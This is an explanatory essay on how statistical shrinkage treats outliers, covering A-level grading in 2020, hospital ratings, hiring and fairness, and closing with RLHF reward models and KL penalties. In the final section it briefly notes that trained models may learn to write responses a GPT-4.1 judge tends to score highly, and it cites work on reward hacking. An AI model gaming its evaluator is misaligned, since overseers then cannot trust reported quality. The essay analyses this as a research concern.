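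Pericchi and Perez also fitted more elaborate models that treat the average and spread as uncertain. The two best lowered the error by 7%, but one of them predicted .291 for Clemente, almost the same as the normal prior's prediction. That model improved mostly by pulling other players, including Munson, closer to the average. The Cauchy models did represent the uncertainty more realistically, since their 80% prediction intervals included Clemente's final average and those of the normal models did not. Two standard tests of model fit slightly favoured the normal priors, but the differences were very small because eighteen scores contain very little information about how often exceptional players occur.

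### A ceiling on anyone's expected error

With a cap or a heavy-tailed prior, the evaluator chooses a rule and then finds out how much protection it offers. Koenker and Gu set the level of protection first, using an idea that Hodges and Lehmann published in 1952. The evaluator puts a ceiling on any person's expected squared error, whatever their true value, and then looks for the rule with the lowest average error among those that never exceed the ceiling.

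Hodges and Lehmann showed that this is the same as partly distrusting the group prior. The evaluator assumes that most true values follow the prior but a small share could come from any distribution, and prepares for the worst one. A larger share means a lower ceiling. When the prior is normal, the solution closely follows the limited translation rule, with smoother transitions and small oscillations around it at the extremes. Statisticians long considered the exact solution too messy to use, but Koenker and Gu compute it for a prior of any shape with modern optimization software.

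In one of their simulations, as with the candidates, the noise and true values are normally distributed with equal variance. The table converts the results to the candidates' scale.

| Share that could come from any distribution | Average squared error | Highest expected squared error for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary shrinkage) | 50 | No limit |
| 5% | 53 | 195 |
| 10% | 55 | 164 |
| 20% | 60 | 136 |
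| 40% | 68 | 115 |
| Raw scores | 100 | 100 |

The first ceiling limits the evaluator's expected error, which was unlimited, to at most 195 and adds 3 points to the average error. Tighter ceilings add more, and lowering the ceiling from 136 to 115 adds 8 points. In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate the prior, which can matter more than the ceiling. When Koenker and Gu estimated its shape from only 100 cases, the average error was 56.5 without a ceiling and 56.7 with the loosest one.

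The ceiling increases average error proportionally more when the prior is very informative. Suppose half the candidates have a true value of 30 and half have 70. An evaluator who knows this can get the average squared error down to about 27, and the loosest ceiling raises it to 31. Here a candidate with a true value of 50 is an outlier despite being exactly average, so the optimal rule reserves some probability for the middle as well as the extremes. A cap on the distance from the average would never do this.

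### A person's own record

All the rules so far treat two people with the same score and the same noise identically. If the evaluator has several results for each person, it can also check how consistent those results are. Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2026), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, use each person's own history to decide how much to shrink that person's average. They want to avoid what they call the "tyranny of the majority", in which the whole group's spread determines the estimate for someone who doesn't resemble the group.

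Their preferred rule combines the two averages:

estimate = W × own average + (1 − W) × group average, with W = 1 − 1/√(R + 1).

R is a ratio of signal to noise. It divides the largest squared distance between any of the person's results and the group average by an estimate of the noise variance in the person's own average. That estimate is based on how much the results change from one occasion to the next. Giacomini and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the true ratio lies between zero and R, and choosing the weight with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best possible weight.

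Suppose two candidates each take the test twice and average 80. The first scores 78 and 82, so R is 1,024 / 4 = 256, W is 0.94 and the estimate is 78.1. The second scores 60 and 100, so R is 2,500 / 400 = 6.25, W is 0.63 and the estimate is 68.9. Ordinary shrinkage, with the noise variance halved because there are two results, gives both candidates 70.

Giving more weight to a person's average when their scores are close together is justified if some people's results really are noisier than others'. If everyone's results are equally noisy, about 22% of candidates would get two scores within 4 points of each other by chance, and the rule would give their averages too much weight. Giacomini and colleagues tested this by simulating 10,000 people with equally noisy results and using two results from each person to predict a third. James–Stein shrinkage had a slightly lower average error when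 true values followed a normal distribution, and individual weights did slightly better when the distribution had heavy tails. The differences were at most 3% of the noise variance.

The gains on real data are also modest. One test used an experiment that sent fictitious job applications to large American employers and measured the gap in how often they contacted men and women. When predicting later gaps for 72 firms, individual weights had a mean squared error 6% lower than James–Stein shrinkage, but only 1% lower than each firm's own past average. In predictions of American men's earnings, the advantage over James–Stein was about 1.5% to 3%. Individual weights are therefore competitive on average error, but we can't tell from these comparisons whether the weights identify the right outliers, because nobody knows the firms' or workers' true values.

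### When the noise has heavy tails

Trusting an extreme score makes sense only if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. All the calculations for the candidates have assumed normal noise, which makes an error of 50 points practically impossible. Real tests can have errors that large, because a marker may enter the wrong candidate's score or a candidate may have seen the questions in advance.

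notstatschat's *Bayesian surprise* (2017), a short statistical blog post, sets out the two opposite cases. If true values have a Cauchy distribution and the noise is normal, a very large observation implies a true value close to the observation. If true values are normal and the noise has a Cauchy distribution, the same observation implies a true value close to the average. The evaluator in effect rejects whichever source of information has the heavier tails, because that is the one more likely to have produced the surprise.

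The table shows how much this matters for the candidates. In the middle column, ability has the Cauchy distribution used earlier and the noise is normal. In the last column, ability is normal and the noise has the Cauchy distribution.

| Score | Heavy-tailed ability | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60.9 | 59.1 |
| 80 | 71.3 | 58.7 |
| 90 | 83.8 | 56.2 |
| 100 | 95.5 | 54.5 |

A candidate who scores 100 is either outstanding or close to average with a mistaken score. When the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare, this candidate gets a lower estimate than one who scores 70, because a 100 is much more likely to be a mistake than a 70 is.

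An evaluator with one score per person cannot tell whether ability or error has the heavy tails, however many candidates it scores. A score is the sum of a true value and an error, so normal ability with Cauchy error gives the same distribution of scores as Cauchy ability with normal error. If both ability and error have heavy tails, an outlier's plausible true values form two clusters, one near the score and one near the group average, so an estimate halfway between them would describe neither possibility well.

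Statisticians first studied heavy-tailed noise, under which a sufficiently extreme observation can lose its influence on the estimate. According to *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006), de Finetti noticed this effect in 1961, Lindley described it in 1968, and Dawid worked out the conditions for it in 1973. Researchers later adapted the idea to conflicts between the prior and the observation in which the prior is at fault. Limited translation and the heavy-tailed priors of Pericchi and Perez address only that problem, and they make the estimate worse if the noise is to blame.

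Koenker and Gu measure the effect of wrongly assuming normal noise. In one simulation, a fifth of the noise came from a distribution three times as wide as the rest. The mean squared error was 1.00 for a method that assumed normal noise and 0.65 for one that allowed for occasional extreme noise and therefore shrank extreme scores more. When the noise really was normal, allowing for extreme noise raised the error from 0.44 to 0.50. Koenker and Gu say an evaluator could guard against wrong assumptions about both the prior and the noise, but that choosing how much to guard against each remains delicate.

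Individual weights have an advantage here, because a freak error is unlikely to occur twice. That holds only if the errors are independent, as Giacomini and colleagues assume. If the same lenient marker grades both of a candidate's papers, both scores may be high only because of the marker's leniency. To choose between the two columns of the table, an evaluator needs evidence beyond the original scores, such as an audit of past marking errors or a second measurement that doesn't share the first one's faults.

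## What happens when a person's score depends on their group's record?

Under Kelley's formula, two people with the same test score get different estimates if their groups have different averages. Suppose candidates from one school average 50, candidates from another average 60, and within each school both the true values and the noise have a standard deviation of 10. B is 0.5, so a score of 70 becomes an estimate of 60 for a candidate from the first school and 65 for one from the second. The first candidate would have to score 80 to get an estimate of 65.

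This handicap equals the gap between the group averages multiplied by B / (1 − B), so it depends heavily on the quality of the test.

| Standard deviation of the noise | B | Gap between estimates for equal scores | Extra points the first candidate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 8 | 40 |

Using the school averages improves prediction. If the schools are the same size, an evaluator that ignores them has to shrink everyone toward the overall average of 55. Its average squared error is 55.6, compared with 50 for an evaluator that uses each school's own average. It also overrates candidates from the first school by 2.2 points on average and underrates those from the second by the same amount.

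Scoring people this way can still seem unjust, because equally able people have unequal chances. Suppose an employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 65, so candidates from the first school need a score of at least 80 and those from the second need at least 70. A candidate whose true value is 75 has a 31% chance of being hired if they come from the first school and a 69% chance if they come from the second. The whole difference comes from how other people from each school have done.

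Two reasonable standards of fairness conflict here. The first is that an estimate should mean the same thing for every group, so that people with an estimate of 65 have an average true value of 65 whichever school they attended. The second is that people with the same true value should have the same prospects. Estimates that use the school averages meet only the first standard, and raw scores meet only the second. No rule can meet both as long as the averages differ and the test is imperfect.

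### Grading pupils without exams

In 2020, England tried to grade a whole year group partly by its schools' records. The government cancelled A-levels that March because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Pupils take these exams at about 18, and universities use the results to choose students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to rank their pupils in each subject and to give the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved (A* to E, or U for ungraded).

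The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers the regulator interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ministers wanted results to stay close to those of earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the technical report on the scheme, explains how the regulator used each school's record to do this. For most classes the method amounted to five steps.

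1. Find the share of the school's pupils who achieved each grade in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Use national data to predict those shares from the pupils' results in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16. Do the same for this year's pupils.
3. Add the difference between the two predictions to the school's past share, scaling the difference down if some pupils have no GCSE record.
4. Hand out the resulting number of each grade in the order of the teachers' ranking.
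5. Shift the grade boundaries nationally to bring overall results into line with a national prediction.

At the school in Ofqual's example, 6.7% of past pupils had earned an A*. Based on GCSE results, 5.2% of those pupils would have been expected to earn one, compared with 6.5% of current pupils. Since 89% of current pupils had GCSE records, their share of A*s was set at 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%, so the top three in a class of 35 got an A*.

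In a class of this size, the teachers' own grades had no effect. Their ranking determined who received the school's A* grades, but it couldn't add another A* and didn't show how far ahead the top pupil was. This makes the method harsher on outliers than Kelley's formula, under which a high enough score always produces a high estimate.

### A strong pupil at a weak school

Suppose 60 pupils at a school took a subject over the previous three years, and two of them got an A but none got an A*. All 60 had GCSE results in the sixth-highest of ten national bands. This year's class has 19 pupils from that band and one from the top band. In the subject Ofqual uses to illustrate the method, 0.2% of pupils in the sixth band get an A*, compared with 36.1% in the top band.

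The strong pupil raises the predicted share of A* grades from 0.2% to 2.0%. Because the school's past share is zero, its new share is 0 + (2.0 − 0.2) = 1.8%. In a class of 20, that is about a third of an A*, too little to award one. The share for an A or better is 7.1%, enough for one pupil, so the strong pupil gets an A. On the scale the regulator used for its final adjustment, this pupil has 587 marks and an A* needs 600, so only a national shift in the boundary could change the result. At a school where a fifth of pupils usually get an A* and the intake hasn't changed, the top four in a class of 20 would receive one.

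An A is a defensible guess for this pupil, since 42.5% of pupils in the top band get exactly that grade. But if 100 such schools each had one such pupil, about 36 of those pupils would probably earn an A* in an exam, and the method would give none of them an A* before the national adjustment. This would be true even if their teachers were certain of an A*, because teachers' grades don't count in classes this large.

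Ofqual's later report on pupils the method might have misjudged, *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, includes a real class of 12 with one outstanding pupil. The changes below are inferred from its figures.

| Rank in class | Teachers' grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | B |
| 2 | C | B |
| 3 | C | C |
| 4 | D | C |
| 5 to 8 | D | D |
| 9 and 10 | D | E |
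| 11 | E | E |
| 12 | E | U |

The teachers placed the top pupil three grades above the second, but the method gave both a B. It lowered the class's grades by only a quarter of a grade on average, so generous marking by the teachers probably doesn't explain the top pupil's two-grade cut. Ofqual judged that the result looked anomalous and that the pupil might have lost out.

### Small classes and accuracy tests

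A school's record is weak evidence if few pupils have taken the subject there. The regulator therefore measured class size as

size = 2 / (1 / current pupils + 1 / past pupils),

which stays small if either number is small. Below a size of 5, pupils simply got their teachers' grades. Above 15, only the statistical prediction counted. In between, the weight on the teachers' grades fell steadily. A class of 8 with 24 past pupils, for example, had a size of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%.

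This was statistically sensible, but it meant that pupils in small classes benefited more from their teachers' generous grading. In Latin, where 72% of schools had small classes, the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.2 points in mathematics. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Roger Taylor said the regulator had known about this problem and couldn't find a solution. He added that the method still gave private schools less of an advantage than the teachers' grades alone would have.

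Ofqual tested the method by using earlier results to predict 2019 grades. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That is a lenient standard when a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. The test also ranked pupils by their actual 2019 marks, whereas in 2020 teachers had to rank them without an exam. Because the accuracy figures are averages, they could also be high even if predictions for outliers were badly wrong.

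### Why the grades did not survive

The regulator issued 718,276 A-level grades in August 2020. Of these, 39.1% were lower than the teachers' grades: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. Only about 2.2% were higher.

Cuts on this scale were less unusual than they seemed. Ofqual reproduces figures from a 2005 study by Dhillon, which compared teachers' estimates with 60,824 exam results in five A-level subjects. About 36% of those results were below the teacher's estimate, close to the figure for 2020. Another 15% were above it, whereas almost none were in 2020. The comparison is rough, because teachers in 2020 knew that their grades might count, but it suggests that pupils lost the chance to beat their teacher's estimate when exams were cancelled.

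Before publishing the results, the regulator searched for outliers whom the method might have misjudged. It looked for pupils whose GCSE results were more than two standard deviations above the class average, whom teachers had ranked first or second, and whose calculated grade differed from the teachers' grade. This search flagged 0.4% of entries. A similar search that used the teachers' grades instead of GCSE results flagged 0.3%. Most of the entries flagged by each search were not flagged by the other.

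Ofqual couldn't establish that any of these grades were wrong, because a brilliant pupil whom the method had underrated would look the same in the data as a good pupil whom the teachers had overrated. The percentages therefore show how common suspicious cases were, not how many pupils the method treated unfairly. The same mechanism could also raise the grades of weak pupils at strong schools, but this attracted much less public concern.

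The regulator planned to correct mistakes on appeal. According to FE Week's *Exams 2020 Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A levels* (2020), pupils couldn't appeal for themselves, but a school could if it had expected its grades to follow a very different pattern from previous years. After a public outcry, the regulator instead withdrew the results and gave every pupil the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

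Taylor said that the method had lost public confidence even where it worked as intended, and doubted that a better algorithm would have been much more acceptable. Pupils would not accept a lower grade based on a ranking and a prediction when they had never had the chance to sit the exam. A better formula could have helped some outliers, such as the top pupil in the class of 12, but pupils would still have been graded without sitting the exam.

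### Which group? The case of hospitals

The A-level method compared pupils with earlier pupils at the same school. For schools with no record in a subject, the regulator considered using national results or those of similar schools, but decided to rely on the teachers' grades. Any evaluator that shrinks scores toward a group average has to choose the group, and the right one is rarely obvious.

Hospital death rates are a well-studied example. Suppose the death rate for heart-attack patients is 18% at hospitals that treat few such cases, 14% at hospitals that treat many, and 15% overall. One small hospital has an observed death rate of 20%, but so few patients that B is 0.8. Shrinking its rate toward the overall average gives an estimate of 16%. Shrinking it toward the average for small hospitals gives 18.4%.

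Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, used the overall average in the mortality ratings on its Hospital Compare website. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber and colleagues (2010) checked those ratings against claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated death rates at hospitals with few cases, and adding the number of cases improved its predictions. Small hospitals looked close to average largely because each had too little evidence to show otherwise.

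There is a case for using the overall average, though. If a small hospital's true death rate is 14%, its estimate averages 14.8% when the evaluator uses the overall average and 17.2% when it uses the average for small hospitals. Using the small-hospital average would penalize a good hospital for deaths at other hospitals of the same size. It would also mean starting from a different assumption for small hospitals, which is awkward if a rating is meant to judge each hospital's own care.

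Patients choosing a hospital have a stronger reason to prefer the second method, because they want to know their likely risk. If small hospitals are more dangerous on average, a patient who knows little else about a hospital should take its size into account. Ratings used to reward or punish hospitals may therefore need different groups from ratings used to guide patients, even when both use the same data.

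### Simulated people

Language models can make a related error when researchers use them to predict how particular people will answer questions. A "digital twin" is a model that receives a person's earlier answers and responds to new questions as that person would. If the model has little relevant information about the person, it may answer the way people of that age, income or political party usually do.

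*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng et al., 2025) compared digital twins with the people they represented in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Detailed personal information helped the twins capture differences between people but did little to improve predictions of anyone's exact answer. The twins also did better for political moderates, as one would expect if unusual views are harder to reproduce.

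Low variation can reduce error when predicting individuals. If predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, squared error is lowest when their standard deviation is a fifth of that of the real answers. But low variation becomes a serious mistake when a researcher treats the twins as a sample of the public, because people with rare opinions will seem even rarer than they are. The narrow range of answers also doesn't prove that the models were shrinking in the statistical sense, since relying on stereotypes would narrow the range too.

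### Candidates about whom little is known

Relying on a group's record can also prevent an evaluator from learning that the record is misleading. An employer who rejects everyone from an unfamiliar background never finds out how those applicants would have performed. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, describe the same problem in university admissions, where the data include later performance only for admitted students.

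One solution is to value uncertainty when choosing whom to interview. Suppose one applicant has an estimate of 60 with a standard deviation of 3, and another has an estimate of 57 with a standard deviation of 9. An employer who looks only at the estimates will choose the first. But if the employer adds one standard deviation to each estimate, to give credit for the chance of exceptional ability, the second applicant leads by 66 to 63. The employer then learns more from the interview about that applicant and others with a similar background, so later estimates will depend less on guesswork.

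Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) tested this approach in *Hiring as Exploration*, using applications for professional jobs at a large American company. They built an algorithm that gave a bonus to applicants whose chances of success were uncertain and updated its estimates as it learned. They compared its choices with those of the company's recruiters and of conventional algorithms, which choose the applicants with the highest predicted success. Both kinds of algorithm selected applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The conventional algorithms selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the one with the uncertainty bonus selected more.

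The study measures quality by whether applicants would get a job offer, so it can't show how well they would have performed at work. It also had to estimate the outcome for applicants the company never interviewed. Still, it shows that an evaluator can sometimes look beyond familiar groups without losing accuracy. Adding a bonus for uncertainty suits interviews because they are fairly cheap and the employer makes many of them. The bonus would be much harder to justify when choosing a surgeon.

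### A right to be an exception

An employer that explores helps people from unfamiliar groups, but does so for its own benefit. Cen and Raghavan argue that individuals are also owed, for their own sake, a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule, meaning one derived from past cases. Under this right, a decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits a particular person merely because it is accurate on average. The greater the possible harm, the more carefully the decision-maker must rule out that the person is an exception.

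Cen and Raghavan start with harm, which sets the standard for two further tests. The first, individualization, is whether the rule considers enough relevant facts about the person, and the second, uncertainty, is how much doubt remains afterwards. Some of that doubt comes from missing information, which a decision-maker can try to collect, and some comes from events that nobody can foresee, so they think individualization can't be enough on its own. They imagine a rule that uses everything known about a newborn baby to decide whether to confine the child for life as a future murderer. Even with complete information, too much about the child's life would remain uncertain to justify so great a harm.

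The right doesn't entitle people to reject a decision just because they dislike it. A rule that respects the right can still lead to mistakes, and a decision-maker can violate it without making one. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, some of the sentences would be appropriate, but the method would be unacceptable in every case. This distinction matters because it is often impossible to find out whether a decision was correct. For example, nobody can prove what grade a pupil would have achieved in an exam that never took place.

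Cen and Raghavan apply their argument to Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a commercial risk score. Loomis objected that the score used his sex and that its method was secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016, partly because including sex made the score more accurate. Cen and Raghavan argue that accuracy across all defendants couldn't settle whether the score was suitable for Loomis. They would require the decision-maker to show that a rule is individualized and certain enough for the harm involved, and would let the person contest that claim.

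The A-level method looks weak by these tests. A pupil could lose a university place because of it. In most classes, only a teacher's ranking distinguished one pupil from another. The regulator knew that individual predictions were uncertain, but each pupil received a single grade with no indication of that uncertainty. Appeals could have provided some of the missing consideration, but only after the harm had begun and only if the school took up the case.

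### All evidence comes from other people

The strongest reply to Cen and Raghavan is that individual evidence is statistical too. A test score predicts job performance only because other people with similar scores have tended to perform in a certain way. Adding someone's degree, work history and references still compares that person with a group, though a smaller and more similar one. Cen and Raghavan largely accept this. They write that even a highly individualized prediction holds a student responsible for the performance of earlier students, though those students are more similar to the one being assessed.

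More detail can also make a prediction worse. Cen and Raghavan describe a medical model that bases its predictions on the most similar past patients. If it uses height and weight from every year of a patient's life instead of only the current figures, it will find fewer matches. The comparison becomes more relevant but rests on less evidence, which is the problem shrinkage is meant to solve.

Ignoring groups' records is also unfair to some people. In the example of the two schools, it underrates candidates from the stronger one. In 2020, abandoning the schools' records meant relying on teachers, who according to Taylor vary considerably in how generously they grade. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades were on average about half a grade higher than in previous years. Pupils with strict teachers gained less than pupils with lenient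 ones, and Taylor expected the inflated grades to affect the next year's applicants, who would compete for the same opportunities.

The teachers' grades may not have treated pupils as individuals either. GCSE results predicted these grades slightly better than they had predicted exam grades in earlier years. According to Tes, the regulator thought this might be because teachers' judgements left out the unpredictable effects of exam day, but also suggested that teachers might have relied too much on past results and overlooked differences between pupils.

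The withdrawn method may not have been worse for able pupils from poor families. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020) reported that the method had reduced poorer pupils' grades by more than other pupils' between B and E, but by less at A* and A. However, a group can do better on average under a rule that badly misjudges some of its best members, so the top pupil in the class of 12 could still have a valid complaint.

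These replies rebut the idea that fairness requires evidence untouched by statistics, but not the demand for better evidence before a decision that could do serious harm. In the example of the two schools, a second test of the same quality would reduce B from 0.5 to 0.33 and halve the weaker-school candidate's handicap from 10 points to 5. Four tests in all would cut the handicap to 2.5 points. The A-level scheme did let pupils provide further evidence of this kind by sitting exams in the autumn, but Taylor acknowledged that this was no real remedy for many of them, because nobody had ensured that they could still take up their university places.

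## Do reward models undervalue unusually good responses?

Even when a reward model scores an unusual response correctly, training on that score can leave the response rare. Developers usually train a language model to earn high rewards while staying close to a reference model, the model that training started from. Staying close discourages responses that the reference model seldom writes. The scores also seem to be biased towards familiar text. Researchers have measured both effects mainly on ordinary responses, so there is little direct evidence about responses that are both unusual and excellent.

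### The pull of the reference model

The standard method looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × distance from the reference model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the new model writes, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its reference probability, then average over responses. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution:

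new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β).

The formula follows from the fact that, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. Such a move changes the objective in proportion to the difference in the two responses' rewards minus β times the difference in their log ratios. This must be zero at the optimum, so reward − β × log(new / reference) is the same for every response, and rearranging gives the formula.

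Any particular paragraph has a tiny probability, so it is easier to compare kinds of response, such as all the jokes that use one pun. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary kind of answer with probability 0.1 and an original kind with probability 0.0001. The ordinary kind is 1,000 times as likely, so the original kind needs a reward that is higher by β × ln(1,000), or about 6.9β, to become equally likely after training. The Bradley–Terry rule converts that difference in reward into the share of comparisons the original answer would have to win.

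| β | Reward lead needed | Comparisons the original answer must win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 59% |

The penalty is almost prohibitive at β = 1 and mild at β = 0.05. Xiao and colleagues use values of β from 0.1 to 1 in their experiments.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, so it pulls toward typical answers. It doesn't shrink the score, though, because the original answer keeps its reward. The strength of the pull also doesn't depend on how reliable the reward is. A more precise test lowers B, but a more precise reward model doesn't weaken the pull unless the developer lowers β.

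Xiao and colleagues therefore argue that the bias remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose people prefer one response to another 70% of the time, but the reference model writes the preferred response only once for every nine times it writes the other. At β = 1, the trained model will then choose the preferred response 21% of the time. If the ratio is 1 to 99, the figure is 2.3%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the less probable response practically disappears, preference collapse. When they sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually made one response far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread.

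Some of that imbalance probably comes from differences in length rather than originality. Xiao and colleagues suspect that these differences explain much of what they saw. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces, so it falls roughly exponentially with length. A long, conventional answer can easily be less probable than a short, original one.

They want a model's answers to match the proportions of people who hold each preference, so that minority tastes survive. Someone who wants only the best answer would instead want the first response every time, but both would consider 21% too low.

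Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards varied output. This term alone doesn't keep the model writing natural language, so their practical version keeps the ordinary penalty for responses whose probability under the reference model is below a threshold. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But the ordinary penalty still applies to the rarest responses, which include gibberish as well as anything truly original.

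The formula also describes an ideal end point, which training can reach only if it samples the original answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) sample 16 responses to each prompt, which is typical. An answer with probability 0.0001 would appear in about one such group in 625, and the reward model can't score it in the others.

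### When a reward model compresses its scores

A reward model might rank responses correctly but space their rewards too closely. If it multiplies every reward by a constant c between 0 and 1, the formula contains exp(c × reward / β), which equals exp(reward / (β / c)), so the effect is the same as replacing β with the larger value β / c. With c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, training proceeds as if β were 0.2, and the original answer needs a true lead of 1.4 instead of 0.69. A developer who notices the compression can cancel it by halving β.

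Some training methods cancel it automatically. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training favours those with rewards above the group's average. Baldo and colleagues note that the original version also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the result for four responses.

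| Rewards | After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2, 4, 6, 6.2 | −1.50, −0.32, 0.85, 0.97 |
| 6.00, 6.01, 6.02, 6.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Halving all the rewards, as in the second row, makes no difference. In the third row, the reward model has compressed only the top of the scale, and the best response's lead over the runner-up drops from 0.89 standard deviations to 0.12. Rescaling can't repair this, because any multiplier large enough to restore the gap at the top would stretch the lower gaps by the same factor.

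The fourth row shows that the division can turn four nearly identical rewards into the same training signal as four very different ones, so trivial differences or noise count as much as real ones. Baldo and colleagues leave the division out. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models often give nearly identical scores to a whole group late in training, when the responses have become more alike. The paper's method gives the reward model access to the internal state of the model in training and teaches it to spread its scores further apart. This raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, by between 5.2% and 8.0%.

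Huang and colleagues update the reward model by treating the response it scored highest in each group as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. This is sensible if those extreme scores are usually right, but if the model has scored a brilliant response lowest, the update reinforces the mistake.

### How much the ranking of the best responses matters

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training depends mostly on the top of the ranking, rather than on telling good responses from bad ones, so compression at the top could matter. The paper measures a response's true quality by its percentile among the reference model's responses, so quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model also assigns percentiles, but may put the responses in the wrong order.

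Their theorem has two parts. The first is that the distance from the reference model depends only on β, however badly the reward model ranks the responses. The second is that the trained model's average quality equals

the average of q(u), weighted by exp(u / β),

where q(u) is the true quality of the responses that the reward model places at percentile u. This average is also the win rate, the chance that the trained model's response beats a random one from the reference model. The weights rise steeply. At β = 0.1, the responses that the reward model places in the top tenth get 63% of the total weight, so errors there affect the result most.

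The table gives win rates, calculated from the formula, for four reward models. The first ranks all responses correctly. The others reverse the order of the best tenth, the better half, or all but the best tenth.

| β | All correct | Best tenth reversed | Better half reversed | Only best tenth correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81% | 80% | 63% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 89% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 92% | 55% | 84% |
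| 0.02 | 98% | 92% | 52% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from simulations of this kind that if a reward model misranks the best responses, the results look acceptable at first, but the win rate collapses as training moves further from the reference model. They also conclude that if it ranks the top 10% correctly, training gets close to the best possible result even when the rest of the ranking is wrong. The last column supports this second conclusion, provided that β is low.

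The first conclusion depends on how many of the top responses are ranked wrongly. If the ranking of the better half is reversed, the model ends up favoring average responses and its win rate falls back toward 50%. The harm is much smaller if only the best tenth is reversed, because the model then favors responses at about the 90th percentile.

A win rate is a poor measure of what happens to outliers. A reward model that gave the best tenth of responses the same top score could still produce a win rate of 95%. If one response in 10,000 contained a real discovery, the percentile scale would rate it only slightly above the next best. The theorem also assumes that a reward depends only on true quality, so it can't describe a reward model that marks down a good response for being strange.

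### Teaching a grader to separate good from excellent

A model in training rarely produces strong responses, so Zhang and colleagues took them from better models and used them to improve rubrics. Each rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that a response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong responses, identified what distinguished them, and added or changed criteria accordingly. In one medical example, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

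The researchers varied the responses used for these comparisons. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from a wider set of strong models. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics, and GPT-4.1 judged the resulting models against Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with the judge about which of two responses was better, first for pairs written by Qwen3-8B and then for pairs written by the weaker base model.

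| Responses used to improve the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, stronger pairs | Agreement, weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
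| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better comparisons produced better models in every domain. When training ran longer, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains until late in the run. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so some of the gain could come from models learning to write responses that it tends to score highly. But scores on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

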